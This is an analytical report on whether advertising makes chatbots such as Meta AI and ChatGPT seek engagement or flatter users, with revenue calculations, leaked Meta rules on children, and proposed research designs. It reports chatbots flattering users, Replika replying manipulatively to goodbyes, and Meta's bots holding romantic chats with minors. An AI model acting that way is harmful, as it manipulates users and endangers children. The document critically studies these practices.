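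Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads people see across its apps, according to Aley's *Ads in Meta AI* (2025). Someone who asks the assistant about hiking trails might later see ads for boots on Instagram. A working group at Japan's communications ministry reviewed how four large platforms handle users' data and found that Meta uses the conversations of people aged 18 and over for advertising, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

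This differs from ChatGPT, where the ad appears under the answer. When Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, listed newer places for ads in July 2026, she named Threads and WhatsApp's Status feature but not Meta AI.

Meta has also started selling subscriptions. Its Meta One bundle costs $7.99 or $19.99 a month, according to EMARKETER, and includes extras in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Subscribers can make more images and videos and get more access to a "Thinking mode" for hard questions. The Next Web's *Meta sells AI subscriptions* calculates that if 5% of Meta AI's users took the cheaper plan, it would bring in about $4.8 billion a year. Meta earns about that much from ads in a week.

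### What a chat is worth to Meta

Meta's ad revenue depends on how many ads it shows and the average price of each one. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of ads rose 14% and the average price rose 12%, which together account for nearly all of the 27% growth in ad revenue. A chatbot without ads of its own can still increase either one. It can bring people back to an app where they see ads, or reveal what they want so that Meta can charge more for each ad.

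Long chats can also cost Meta money. Zuckerberg says the company earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user. Suppose one of them is worth $300 a year and spends an hour a day in Meta's apps. Meta then earns about 82 cents an hour from her. If she spends ten of those minutes talking to a character instead, she sees a sixth fewer ads, and Meta loses about 14 cents a day plus the cost of computing. To make up for the lost ads alone, the remaining ads would have to earn 20% more, which is a lot to expect from the extra information her chats provide.

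Meta does much better financially if a chatbot character gets a user to open Instagram when she otherwise wouldn't have. An ad-funded company with this arrangement therefore has a strong incentive to encourage return visits and a weaker one to prolong conversations. Those incentives are close to those of a company selling flat-price subscriptions, so Meta AI is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that shows an ad after every few messages.

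Personal conversations may be especially useful for choosing ads. Fortune (2025), citing Business Insider, reported that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said many users shared highly personal details. The workers also said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. But people may become more guarded once they know about the ads. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta introduced an incognito mode and said that even the company can't see those conversations.

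### Characters that write first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a Meta project called Omni, which trained AI Studio characters to send messages without being asked. The report drew on documents at Alignerr, which supplies Meta with data labelers. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the feature would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

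For example, a character called The Maestro of Movie Magic might ask whether the user had found any new favourite soundtracks, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). The site also reported that Meta hoped the feature would increase engagement but had not designed it as a remedy for loneliness.

Under Meta's rules, a character could write first only if the user had started a conversation and sent at least five messages within 14 days, and it could then send one follow-up, according to The Decoder. Windows Report's *AI might not be your best friend* reported that the character would not try again if the user ignored that message, and that Meta said it was still testing the feature.

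These limits protect people who have lost interest more than they protect someone who is lonely and always replies. Five messages is also a low threshold, since a person can send that many in a couple of minutes while trying out a character. On Instagram, a character's messages appear alongside messages from friends, so they may be harder to ignore than ordinary app notifications.

Omni is plain evidence that Meta sought engagement, because the guidelines named retention as a goal. It is less clear that ads were the reason. Meta started the project before it used conversations to choose ads, so a chat with a character then earned it no ad revenue directly. The chat could still earn some indirectly, because someone who opened Instagram to answer a character might stay to scroll. The link to advertising was therefore more immediate than at OpenAI, which had only planned ads when it released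 its flattering update.

Meta also watches engagement when it tests new models. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that tests of Muse Spark, the model behind the rebuilt assistant, had shown "meaningful engagement gains" that grew with each new version. After the launch, sessions per user rose by a double-digit percentage. Muse Spark was a much better model than the one it replaced, so people may have found it more useful. Li didn't say whether engagement decided which version Meta released. OpenAI, which had no ads to sell at the time, had looked at the same kind of figure when it chose HH.

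### The leaked rules on children

The most serious evidence against Meta concerns what it allowed its chatbots to say to children. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, quotes a rule allowing a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

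In one example, the rules allowed a chatbot to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that it treasured the child's body. But they prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. The policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but Stone admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers.

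Stone's explanation is hard to accept as it stands. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The passages in question were worked examples on one of the most sensitive subjects covered, which makes an oversight less likely, even in a very long document. Meta also declined to release the revised version, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced them.

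The rules as a whole look more like the work of a company reluctant to forbid things than of one that planned each permission to increase use. The document set out what was acceptable, which it said was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and nothing Reuters quoted from it mentions engagement or ads. Romance does go with longer conversations, as Moore and colleagues found in the chat logs of people with delusions, so the rules could be read as a strategy for keeping children hooked. But the same document also let Meta AI write two things that would do little to bring users back: a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people and, provided it carried a disclaimer, an article with a false medical claim about a living British royal.

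Meta may still have had a commercial reason to keep its rules loose. It may have believed that tighter rules would make its characters dull, and the published passages don't rule that out.

### Teenagers, regulators and the courts

By late January 2026, Meta had paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, according to Tom's Guide (2026). Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s two months earlier. Both companies accepted less use by young people after public criticism, but the loss mattered far less to Meta, whose business hardly depended on the characters.

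The Federal Trade Commission included Meta and Instagram in its September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. The Japanese working group's November 2026 report examined the use of conversations for ads but not how the chatbots treat people.

Meta's biggest settlement of 2026 was over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. In August it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with 48 US states, Veiga reported. It also promised to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. Those commitments could change which children come across Meta AI, but the settlement isn't a finding about chatbots, so it isn't evidence that ads made Meta's chatbots more harmful than ChatGPT.

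### Meta AI, ChatGPT and Replika side by side

The table compares Meta's chatbots with ChatGPT before February 2026 and with Replika, the companion app that comes closest to living on subscriptions alone.

| | Meta AI and its characters | ChatGPT before ads | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue source | Mostly ads elsewhere in Meta's apps, chosen partly from chats since December 2025 | Subscriptions, business customers and investors | Subscriptions |
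| Unprompted messages | Tested in 2025, with one follow-up at most | Pulse, an assistant that prepared updates unasked | No published rules, but manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes in a test |
| Companionship features | Characters with memory and a chosen personality | Memory and a choice of personalities | An AI friend or partner, with paid relationship modes |
| Protection of minors | Rules allowed romantic talk with children until August 2025; characters paused for teenagers by January 2026 | Erotic chat planned for adults only | Italy's regulator cited risks to children in 2023 |
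| Measured sycophancy | Meta's models sided with users; no separate score for Meta AI | OpenAI's models sided with users; 62% of arguments supported them in one experiment | Not in the same tests |

Meta looks clearly worse in one row, the protection of minors. Part of that apparent difference may arise because Reuters obtained Meta's rules, while nobody has published an equivalent document from Replika or from OpenAI's early years. Character.AI had no ads when Megan Garcia's son used it, so ad revenue can't explain the harm she alleged.

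The other rows give the business-model hypothesis little support. Replika charged for romance, xAI gave its character Ani an affection score, and OpenAI set a target for daily users. Meta's one-message limit is restrained compared with Replika's objections when people tried to leave, but no one has run the same goodbye test on Meta's characters.

The sycophancy row is nearly useless here because Conlon and Schwardmann published no averages by company, and Han and colleagues' experiment on Meta's chatbot didn't measure flattery directly.

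### Why ads can't take all the credit or blame

Even if Meta's chatbots were clearly worse, that wouldn't show that ads were the cause, because Meta differs from the other companies in many other ways.

Meta owns a social network, so it can put a character in the same inbox as someone's friends and draw on habits people formed years before chatbots existed. OpenAI had to persuade people to open a new app. A subscription-funded social network that added characters would have the same advantage as Meta.

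Meta's audience is also different. Many teenagers use Instagram for company and entertainment, while many people use ChatGPT to get work done. A character on Instagram could therefore attract more romantic conversations than ChatGPT even if both used the same model and rules.

Meta also replaced the model behind Meta AI in April 2026, so a complaint about the assistant's behaviour in 2025 may be weak evidence of how it behaves now.

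Meta's culture is harder to separate from advertising. On both earnings calls, Li named "our ability to deliver engaging experiences for our community" as the first of two things that drive Meta's revenue, and she reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in the year to the second quarter. People who have spent their careers raising such figures will probably judge a chatbot by them too, however it makes money. But Meta presumably learned to care about time spent because advertisers paid for it, so treating culture as a wholly separate cause would understate the effect of advertising.

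A better test would follow the same assistant over time. Meta began using conversations for ads on 16 December 2025 and changed the model the following April. For about four months in between, the revenue from a chat was different, perhaps without any change to the underlying model. Researchers with saved conversations from before and after December could check whether Meta AI began asking more questions about what people wanted to buy, or flattering them more, and whether rival chatbots changed similarly. The comparison would miss any changes Meta made in advance, and a company may take longer than four months to respond to a new source of income.

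### An agent that keeps its chats from the ad system

Meta has since released a product that further weakens the link between ads and behaviour. Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a personal agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks such as booking travel or sending email. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent "doesn't share a person's conversations" with the company's ad systems. Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

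Muse still contacts people first. Meta advertises that Muse makes unprompted suggestions, such as turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Users can also name their agent and give it a face. Unprompted messages and a personality, the two features of Meta's characters that looked most like engagement-seeking, therefore also appear in a product that Meta says is cut off from its ad data.

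Some unprompted messages have a good reason. An agent watching for a cheaper flight has to write first when it finds one, and most people would want it to. A character asking about soundtracks has no such reason to write first. Muse also belongs to an advertising company, which gains if the agent keeps people inside WhatsApp, so we can't tell from Muse what Meta would have built without ads.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, and he expects it to eventually earn more per person than Meta's existing apps.

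That fee would give Meta little reason to prolong a conversation. If the fee were 2%, a $200 purchase would earn Meta $4 whether the customer had sent one message or fifty. But Meta would have an incentive to steer people towards buying, and towards sellers who pay, which is close to the bias Brin and Page feared from ads in search engines.

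## Would advertising increase sycophancy and engagement-seeking?

Comparing Meta with OpenAI can't isolate the effect of ads because the companies differ in too many other ways. ChatGPT is a better case, since OpenAI added ads when it already had hundreds of millions of users and a history of flattering them. Whether ads make ChatGPT's behaviour worse depends largely on how they change what OpenAI earns from longer conversations.

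### What one more message is worth

Under a flat subscription, an extra message costs the company computing and earns nothing directly. It pays off only if it later helps persuade someone to subscribe or renew. With ads, the message also brings a chance of immediate revenue:

value of one more message = *a* × *k* × *p* − *c*

Here *a* is the chance that the answer carries an ad, *k* is the chance that the user clicks on it, *p* is the price of a click and *c* is the cost of computing.

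Rough figures exist for most of these. An answer costs about a third of a cent (Harvey, 2026, *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*). The largest publicly known advertising account paid $1.72 a click (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). In a test of 50,000 prompts, SE Ranking found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). The table uses 28% for shopping questions and assumes that 1% of people click.

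Rijo also reports that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while computing for that user costs about $5. Ads therefore cover about a fifth of the cost of the average message from a free user. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply revenue of about $40 per free user.

| Extra message | Ad revenue (cents) | Computing (cents) | Net value (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus subscriber | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
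| Free user, on a topic where OpenAI bars ads | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Free user, average in 2026 | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| Free user, shopping question | 0.48 | 0.33 | +0.15 |
| Free user, average if ads earned $40 a year | 2.64 | 0.33 | +2.31 |

With these numbers, the average message would make money once ads appear on more than about 19% of answers. It still loses money now, but a shopping question already makes some. Ads therefore give OpenAI a direct reason to prolong certain conversations, which subscriptions never did. OpenAI could also act on that reason sooner, because an A/B test can show a change in ad revenue within days, while it takes months to learn whether longer conversations lead to renewals.

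Cheaper computing would strengthen the incentive. If computing costs fell by 90%, ads on 2% of answers would be enough to cover the cost of a free user's extra messages, while a subscriber's extra messages would still bring in no extra revenue.

The price of a click could fall too. Rijo describes a study by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that a US visit from a ChatGPT ad brought shops $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* that most advertisers saw no sales from the ChatGPT ad visits. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a ChatGPT click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wants the same return as on Google. At that price, and with 1% of people clicking, an extra message would lose money even if every answer carried an ad.

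### Why long conversations may not pay

Advertisers pay mainly to reach people who are about to buy something. Someone who has sent three messages comparing washing machines is worth more to them than someone who has spent three hours talking about her childhood. Once the shopper has chosen a machine, more conversation adds little, and clicking an ad takes her out of ChatGPT. Ads of this kind give a chatbot company a reason to steer people towards a purchase, which is a problem of its own, but not to prolong their conversations.

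ChatGPT's ads don't follow buying intent very closely, though. They appeared in 47% of US desktop users' conversations about video games, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026). MediaPost also found them on irrelevant topics. A gamer can chat for hours without planning to buy anything. If advertisers keep paying to reach such users, the incentive to prolong conversations will extend well beyond conversations about shopping.

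OpenAI also bars ads near sensitive topics such as mental health. If the rule works, ads add no direct reason to prolong the conversations in which emotional dependence seems most likely. NYU Stern doubts that a language model can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The rule also leaves an indirect incentive. A man who opens ChatGPT every evening because he is lonely may also ask it about headphones, so his habit can earn OpenAI ad revenue even if the conversations that formed it carry no ads.

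Another objection is that OpenAI would lose subscribers if users distrusted it. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from 240 free users. Doubling ad revenue from about 1.1 billion free users would add $1.1 billion a year, but OpenAI would lose the same amount if 4.6 million people cancelled Plus. That gives it a strong reason to avoid anything subscribers would notice and resent, but a weaker reason to avoid flattery, because people often don't recognise it.

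If OpenAI comes to depend more on plans with ads, cancelled Plus subscriptions may also matter less to it. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) found in four experiments with 1,063 people that offering a single plan with ads attracted free users but also tempted paying subscribers to downgrade. Offering two such plans reduced the downgrading. The choices were hypothetical, but OpenAI has also forecast a shift from Plus to Go, which carries ads.

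Ads could even reduce the pressure on free users to subscribe. Without ads, a free user who never subscribes only costs the company money, so the company has a strong reason to keep nudging her to pay. OpenAI says ads help fund the Free and Go plans, which should make it less inclined to nudge her. The effect is probably small, because ads so far cover only about a fifth of the cost of the computing she uses. Ads also give OpenAI a lasting reason to bring her back, even if she is unlikely ever to subscribe.

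The case that ads would increase sycophancy is weaker than the case that they would increase engagement-seeking. Flattery raises ad revenue only if it makes people use the chatbot more or buy more, and the evidence that flattery brings people back is mixed.

Flattery about purchases is a more specific danger. Suppose a user asks whether to buy a $3,000 bicycle that she can barely afford. She is more likely to click on a bicycle ad if ChatGPT praises the plan than if it suggests waiting. If OpenAI compared model versions by ad revenue, it could end up choosing one that encourages spending, though no published evidence shows that it compares them this way.

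### Two models of ads and subscriptions

Economists have begun to model chatbots that can earn money from both ads and subscriptions. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, ask when a company should put an ad in an answer to a free user. In their model an ad earns money now but makes the user more likely to leave, while an ad-free answer builds up good experience that eventually leads her to subscribe. The company should show the ad when

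*R* × *P* ≥ β × (*W*_free − *W*_ad)

*R* is what the ad earns if she uses the answer, and *P* is the chance that she does. *W*_free is what the company can expect to earn from her later if it leaves the ad out, and *W*_ad is what it can expect to earn from her later if it puts the ad in. β, between 0 and 1, is how much the company cares about later earnings.

Suppose the ad would earn 2 cents and she has a 90% chance of using the answer, so showing the ad is worth 1.8 cents. Leaving it out raises her chance of subscribing by 1 in 5,000, and a subscriber is worth $120. That makes the ad-free answer worth 2.4 cents, so a patient company (β close to 1) should leave the ad out. If her chance rose by only 1 in 10,000, the ad-free answer would be worth 1.2 cents and the company should show the ad.

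A higher subscription price gives the company more reason to show ad-free answers to users who are close to subscribing. Competition has a similar effect because users with a good alternative are less likely to put up with ads, though this result needs an extra assumption about how rivals affect the long-run value of ad-free answers. In a simulation with 500 users, always showing ads brought in money early but left the company with fewer users and subscribers, and removing the ads later didn't reverse these losses.

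The model covers only part of the problem, because the company decides only whether to include an ad. In it, users' questions arrive at random whatever the chatbot says, so the chatbot can't prolong a conversation with a teasing question or win anyone over with praise. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ads drive people away, which nobody has measured for ChatGPT over a long period. Their main version assumes that ads encourage people to subscribe, but a variant in the appendix assumes the opposite.

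Ji and colleagues study the whole set of plans instead of a single answer. Without ads, their company offers nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least. Ads can change that, because the model assumes that a better chatbot makes its ads more valuable. For someone in that half, the quality the company supplies is

*q* = (2θ − 1)(1 − δα) + λα

or zero if the result is negative. As before, θ is how much she values quality. The ad load α runs from 0 to 1, δ is the share of the chatbot's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys, and λ is how much better service adds to ad revenue. The company would show this person as many ads as it can, so a legal limit on ads sets α directly. The table takes a user with θ = 0.4 and sets δ at 0.6 and λ at 0.2.

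| Limit on ads (α) | Quality supplied | Quality left after the ads' interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ads allowed) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 1 (no limit) | 0.120 | 0.048 |

Stricter limits leave this user with a worse chatbot, because the company no longer earns enough from her to justify a better one. But limits can help consumers as a group. In an example where ads do more damage (δ = 0.9), Ji and colleagues found that total consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, was 0.049 with a limit of 0.78, 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. People who pay to avoid ads can also be worse off. If the plans with ads get worse, subscribers have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

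These results depend on the assumption that the company has no competitors and commits to its plans in advance. "Quality" in the model is always good for the user, so it can't represent flattery that users enjoy but later regret. Neither paper establishes whether ads make a chatbot more sycophantic. A model that could address the question would need to combine the ads and subscriptions in this model with the company's choice, in Ichihashi and Kim's model, of how addictive to make its product.

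### Anthropic's pledge, Altman's reply and Hitzig's warning

The companies argued publicly about the same incentives in February 2026. On 4 February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, including separate ads beside the conversation. It said that if a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether this was a chance to sell something.

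Anthropic's example of trouble sleeping fits OpenAI's plans poorly, because it is plausibly a health topic, and OpenAI doesn't allow ads on those. Anthropic's more general arguments are stronger. It said that developers still don't fully understand how the goals they set turn into a model's behaviour, so an ad-funded system could have unpredictable results. It also said that ad incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI has set such targets, so this concern applies to it.

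Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, so it had a commercial interest in making ads look bad. It published its pledge to keep Claude ad-free alongside a Super Bowl commercial, and Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that ads could become the main difference between AI brands. The pledge does not mention that a subscription company also needs people to come back. It is also not permanent, since Anthropic says only that it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it had to revisit the decision.

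Altman called Anthropic's commercial funny but "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* quotes him as saying OpenAI would never run ads the way Anthropic depicted them because "we know our users would reject that". His reply answers the charge that ads would intrude on ChatGPT's advice, but not the argument that even well-separated ads reward a company for increasing use. Users would find the effects of that incentive much harder to detect and reject.

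Altman defended ads mainly as a way to widen access. He said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI had to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions, and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude. He left out Claude's free version, but the trade-off is real, since someone has to pay for free users' computing. Altman also had an interest in defending ads, which OpenAI began testing days later.

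Zoë Hitzig's objection is harder to dismiss as marketing. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, and resigned the week the ad test began. Her *New York Times* essay, which DT Next ran in India as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, doesn't call ads immoral. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions. She pointed out that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes, then dropped it under pressure from a business that rewarded engagement. ChatGPT's users have confided far more, and she thinks this creates a potential for manipulation that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

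Hitzig was not selling a rival chatbot, though anyone who resigns over a decision has some stake in its turning out badly. Her essay offers less inside evidence about sycophancy than her job might suggest. She bases her claim that OpenAI was already making ChatGPT more flattering on reports that the company optimised for daily users, and she calls the link to flattery only "likely".

She also rejects the choice between ads and expensive subscriptions. She suggests, among other things, a surcharge on business customers to fund free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. At $5 per user, computing for 1.1 billion free users would cost about $5.5 billion a year. Business customers pay OpenAI roughly $20 billion a year, over 40% of its revenue, so the surcharge would have to add about a quarter to their bills, and some would probably switch to a cheaper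 supplier. Her other proposals would allow ads but put users' data under a board with binding powers or a trust with a legal duty to users. Those would limit how advertisers exploit what people confide, but wouldn't by themselves stop a company from trying to increase use.

### Comparing countries and plans

OpenAI's rollout made it possible to test some of this. Ads reached the United States months before they reached Europe, and within each country they appeared on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus. Researchers could therefore compare changes in use between countries and between plans:

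effect of ads = (change on Free − change on Plus) with ads − (change on Free − change on Plus) without ads

Suppose that after ads arrived in Britain in June, messages per person rose by 9% on the free plan and 4% on Plus. In Germany, which had no ads until late August, the increases were 5% and 3%. The estimated effect of ads is (9 − 4) − (5 − 3), or three percentage points. Subtracting the change on Plus removes anything that affected all British users, such as a news story about ChatGPT. Subtracting the German difference removes anything that affected free users everywhere, such as a new message limit.

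Researchers could compare return visits, reminders and conversation length in the same way. They could also look for interface changes, such as suggested follow-up questions that appear only on plans with ads.

Ads may also change who uses each plan. Some people will upgrade to avoid them, and CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, notes that free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer daily messages. If the lightest users leave, average use rises even if nobody who stays uses the chatbot more. To avoid mistaking this for an increase in individual use, researchers should keep each person in the group they belonged to before ads arrived, whatever they did afterwards.

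The more serious limitation is that all plans may share the same model. If OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to be more engaging because of ads, British free users, German free users and Plus subscribers would all get the new version, so the estimated effect would be zero. The comparison can detect how people respond to ads and any changes OpenAI makes only where ads run, but it can't detect the change in training that critics fear most. It would also miss anything OpenAI did before February to prepare for ads.

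Even a fall in use would be hard to interpret. If annoyance at ads reduced ChatGPT use by 5% while a more engaging interface increased it by 3%, researchers would see a drop of about 2% and might conclude that OpenAI hadn't tried to increase engagement.

Kaiser and Schulze's study is the closest published evidence. Rijo reports that they tracked 1,898 online shops for 60 weeks, using the European Union, where ChatGPT still had no ads, as the comparison. They also compared ChatGPT's unpaid referrals with Google's to control for changes that affected a whole shop or market. After ads arrived, ChatGPT sent shops an estimated 6–8% fewer unpaid visitors, who bought at the same rate as before. People may have used ChatGPT less for shopping, trusted its links less, or clicked on ads instead. The study didn't measure conversation length or how much ChatGPT flattered users, and no published study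 of the rollout appears to have done so.

A randomised trial would measure people's response to ads more reliably. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes one in which a search service assigned users to seven different ways of setting the number of ads. About 8.4% of users in the main group searched on a given day. In two of the other six groups, that share was measurably lower, by about 0.1 percentage points, though the comparison covered only 22 days. OpenAI could run the same kind of test on ChatGPT's free users and publish the results.

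To find out whether ads affect training, researchers would need OpenAI's records from before and after February 2026, showing which reward signals it used and which metrics it relied on to decide each release. If ad revenue suddenly became a factor in those decisions, that would be strong evidence of an effect.

Without those records, researchers could give the same prompts to OpenAI's models from before and after the change, and to Anthropic's models from the same months. If OpenAI's models became more flattering while Anthropic's did not, ads would be one possible explanation. But the comparison would cover only two companies, one of which was also dealing with lawsuits over sycophancy and rewriting its rules on flattery.
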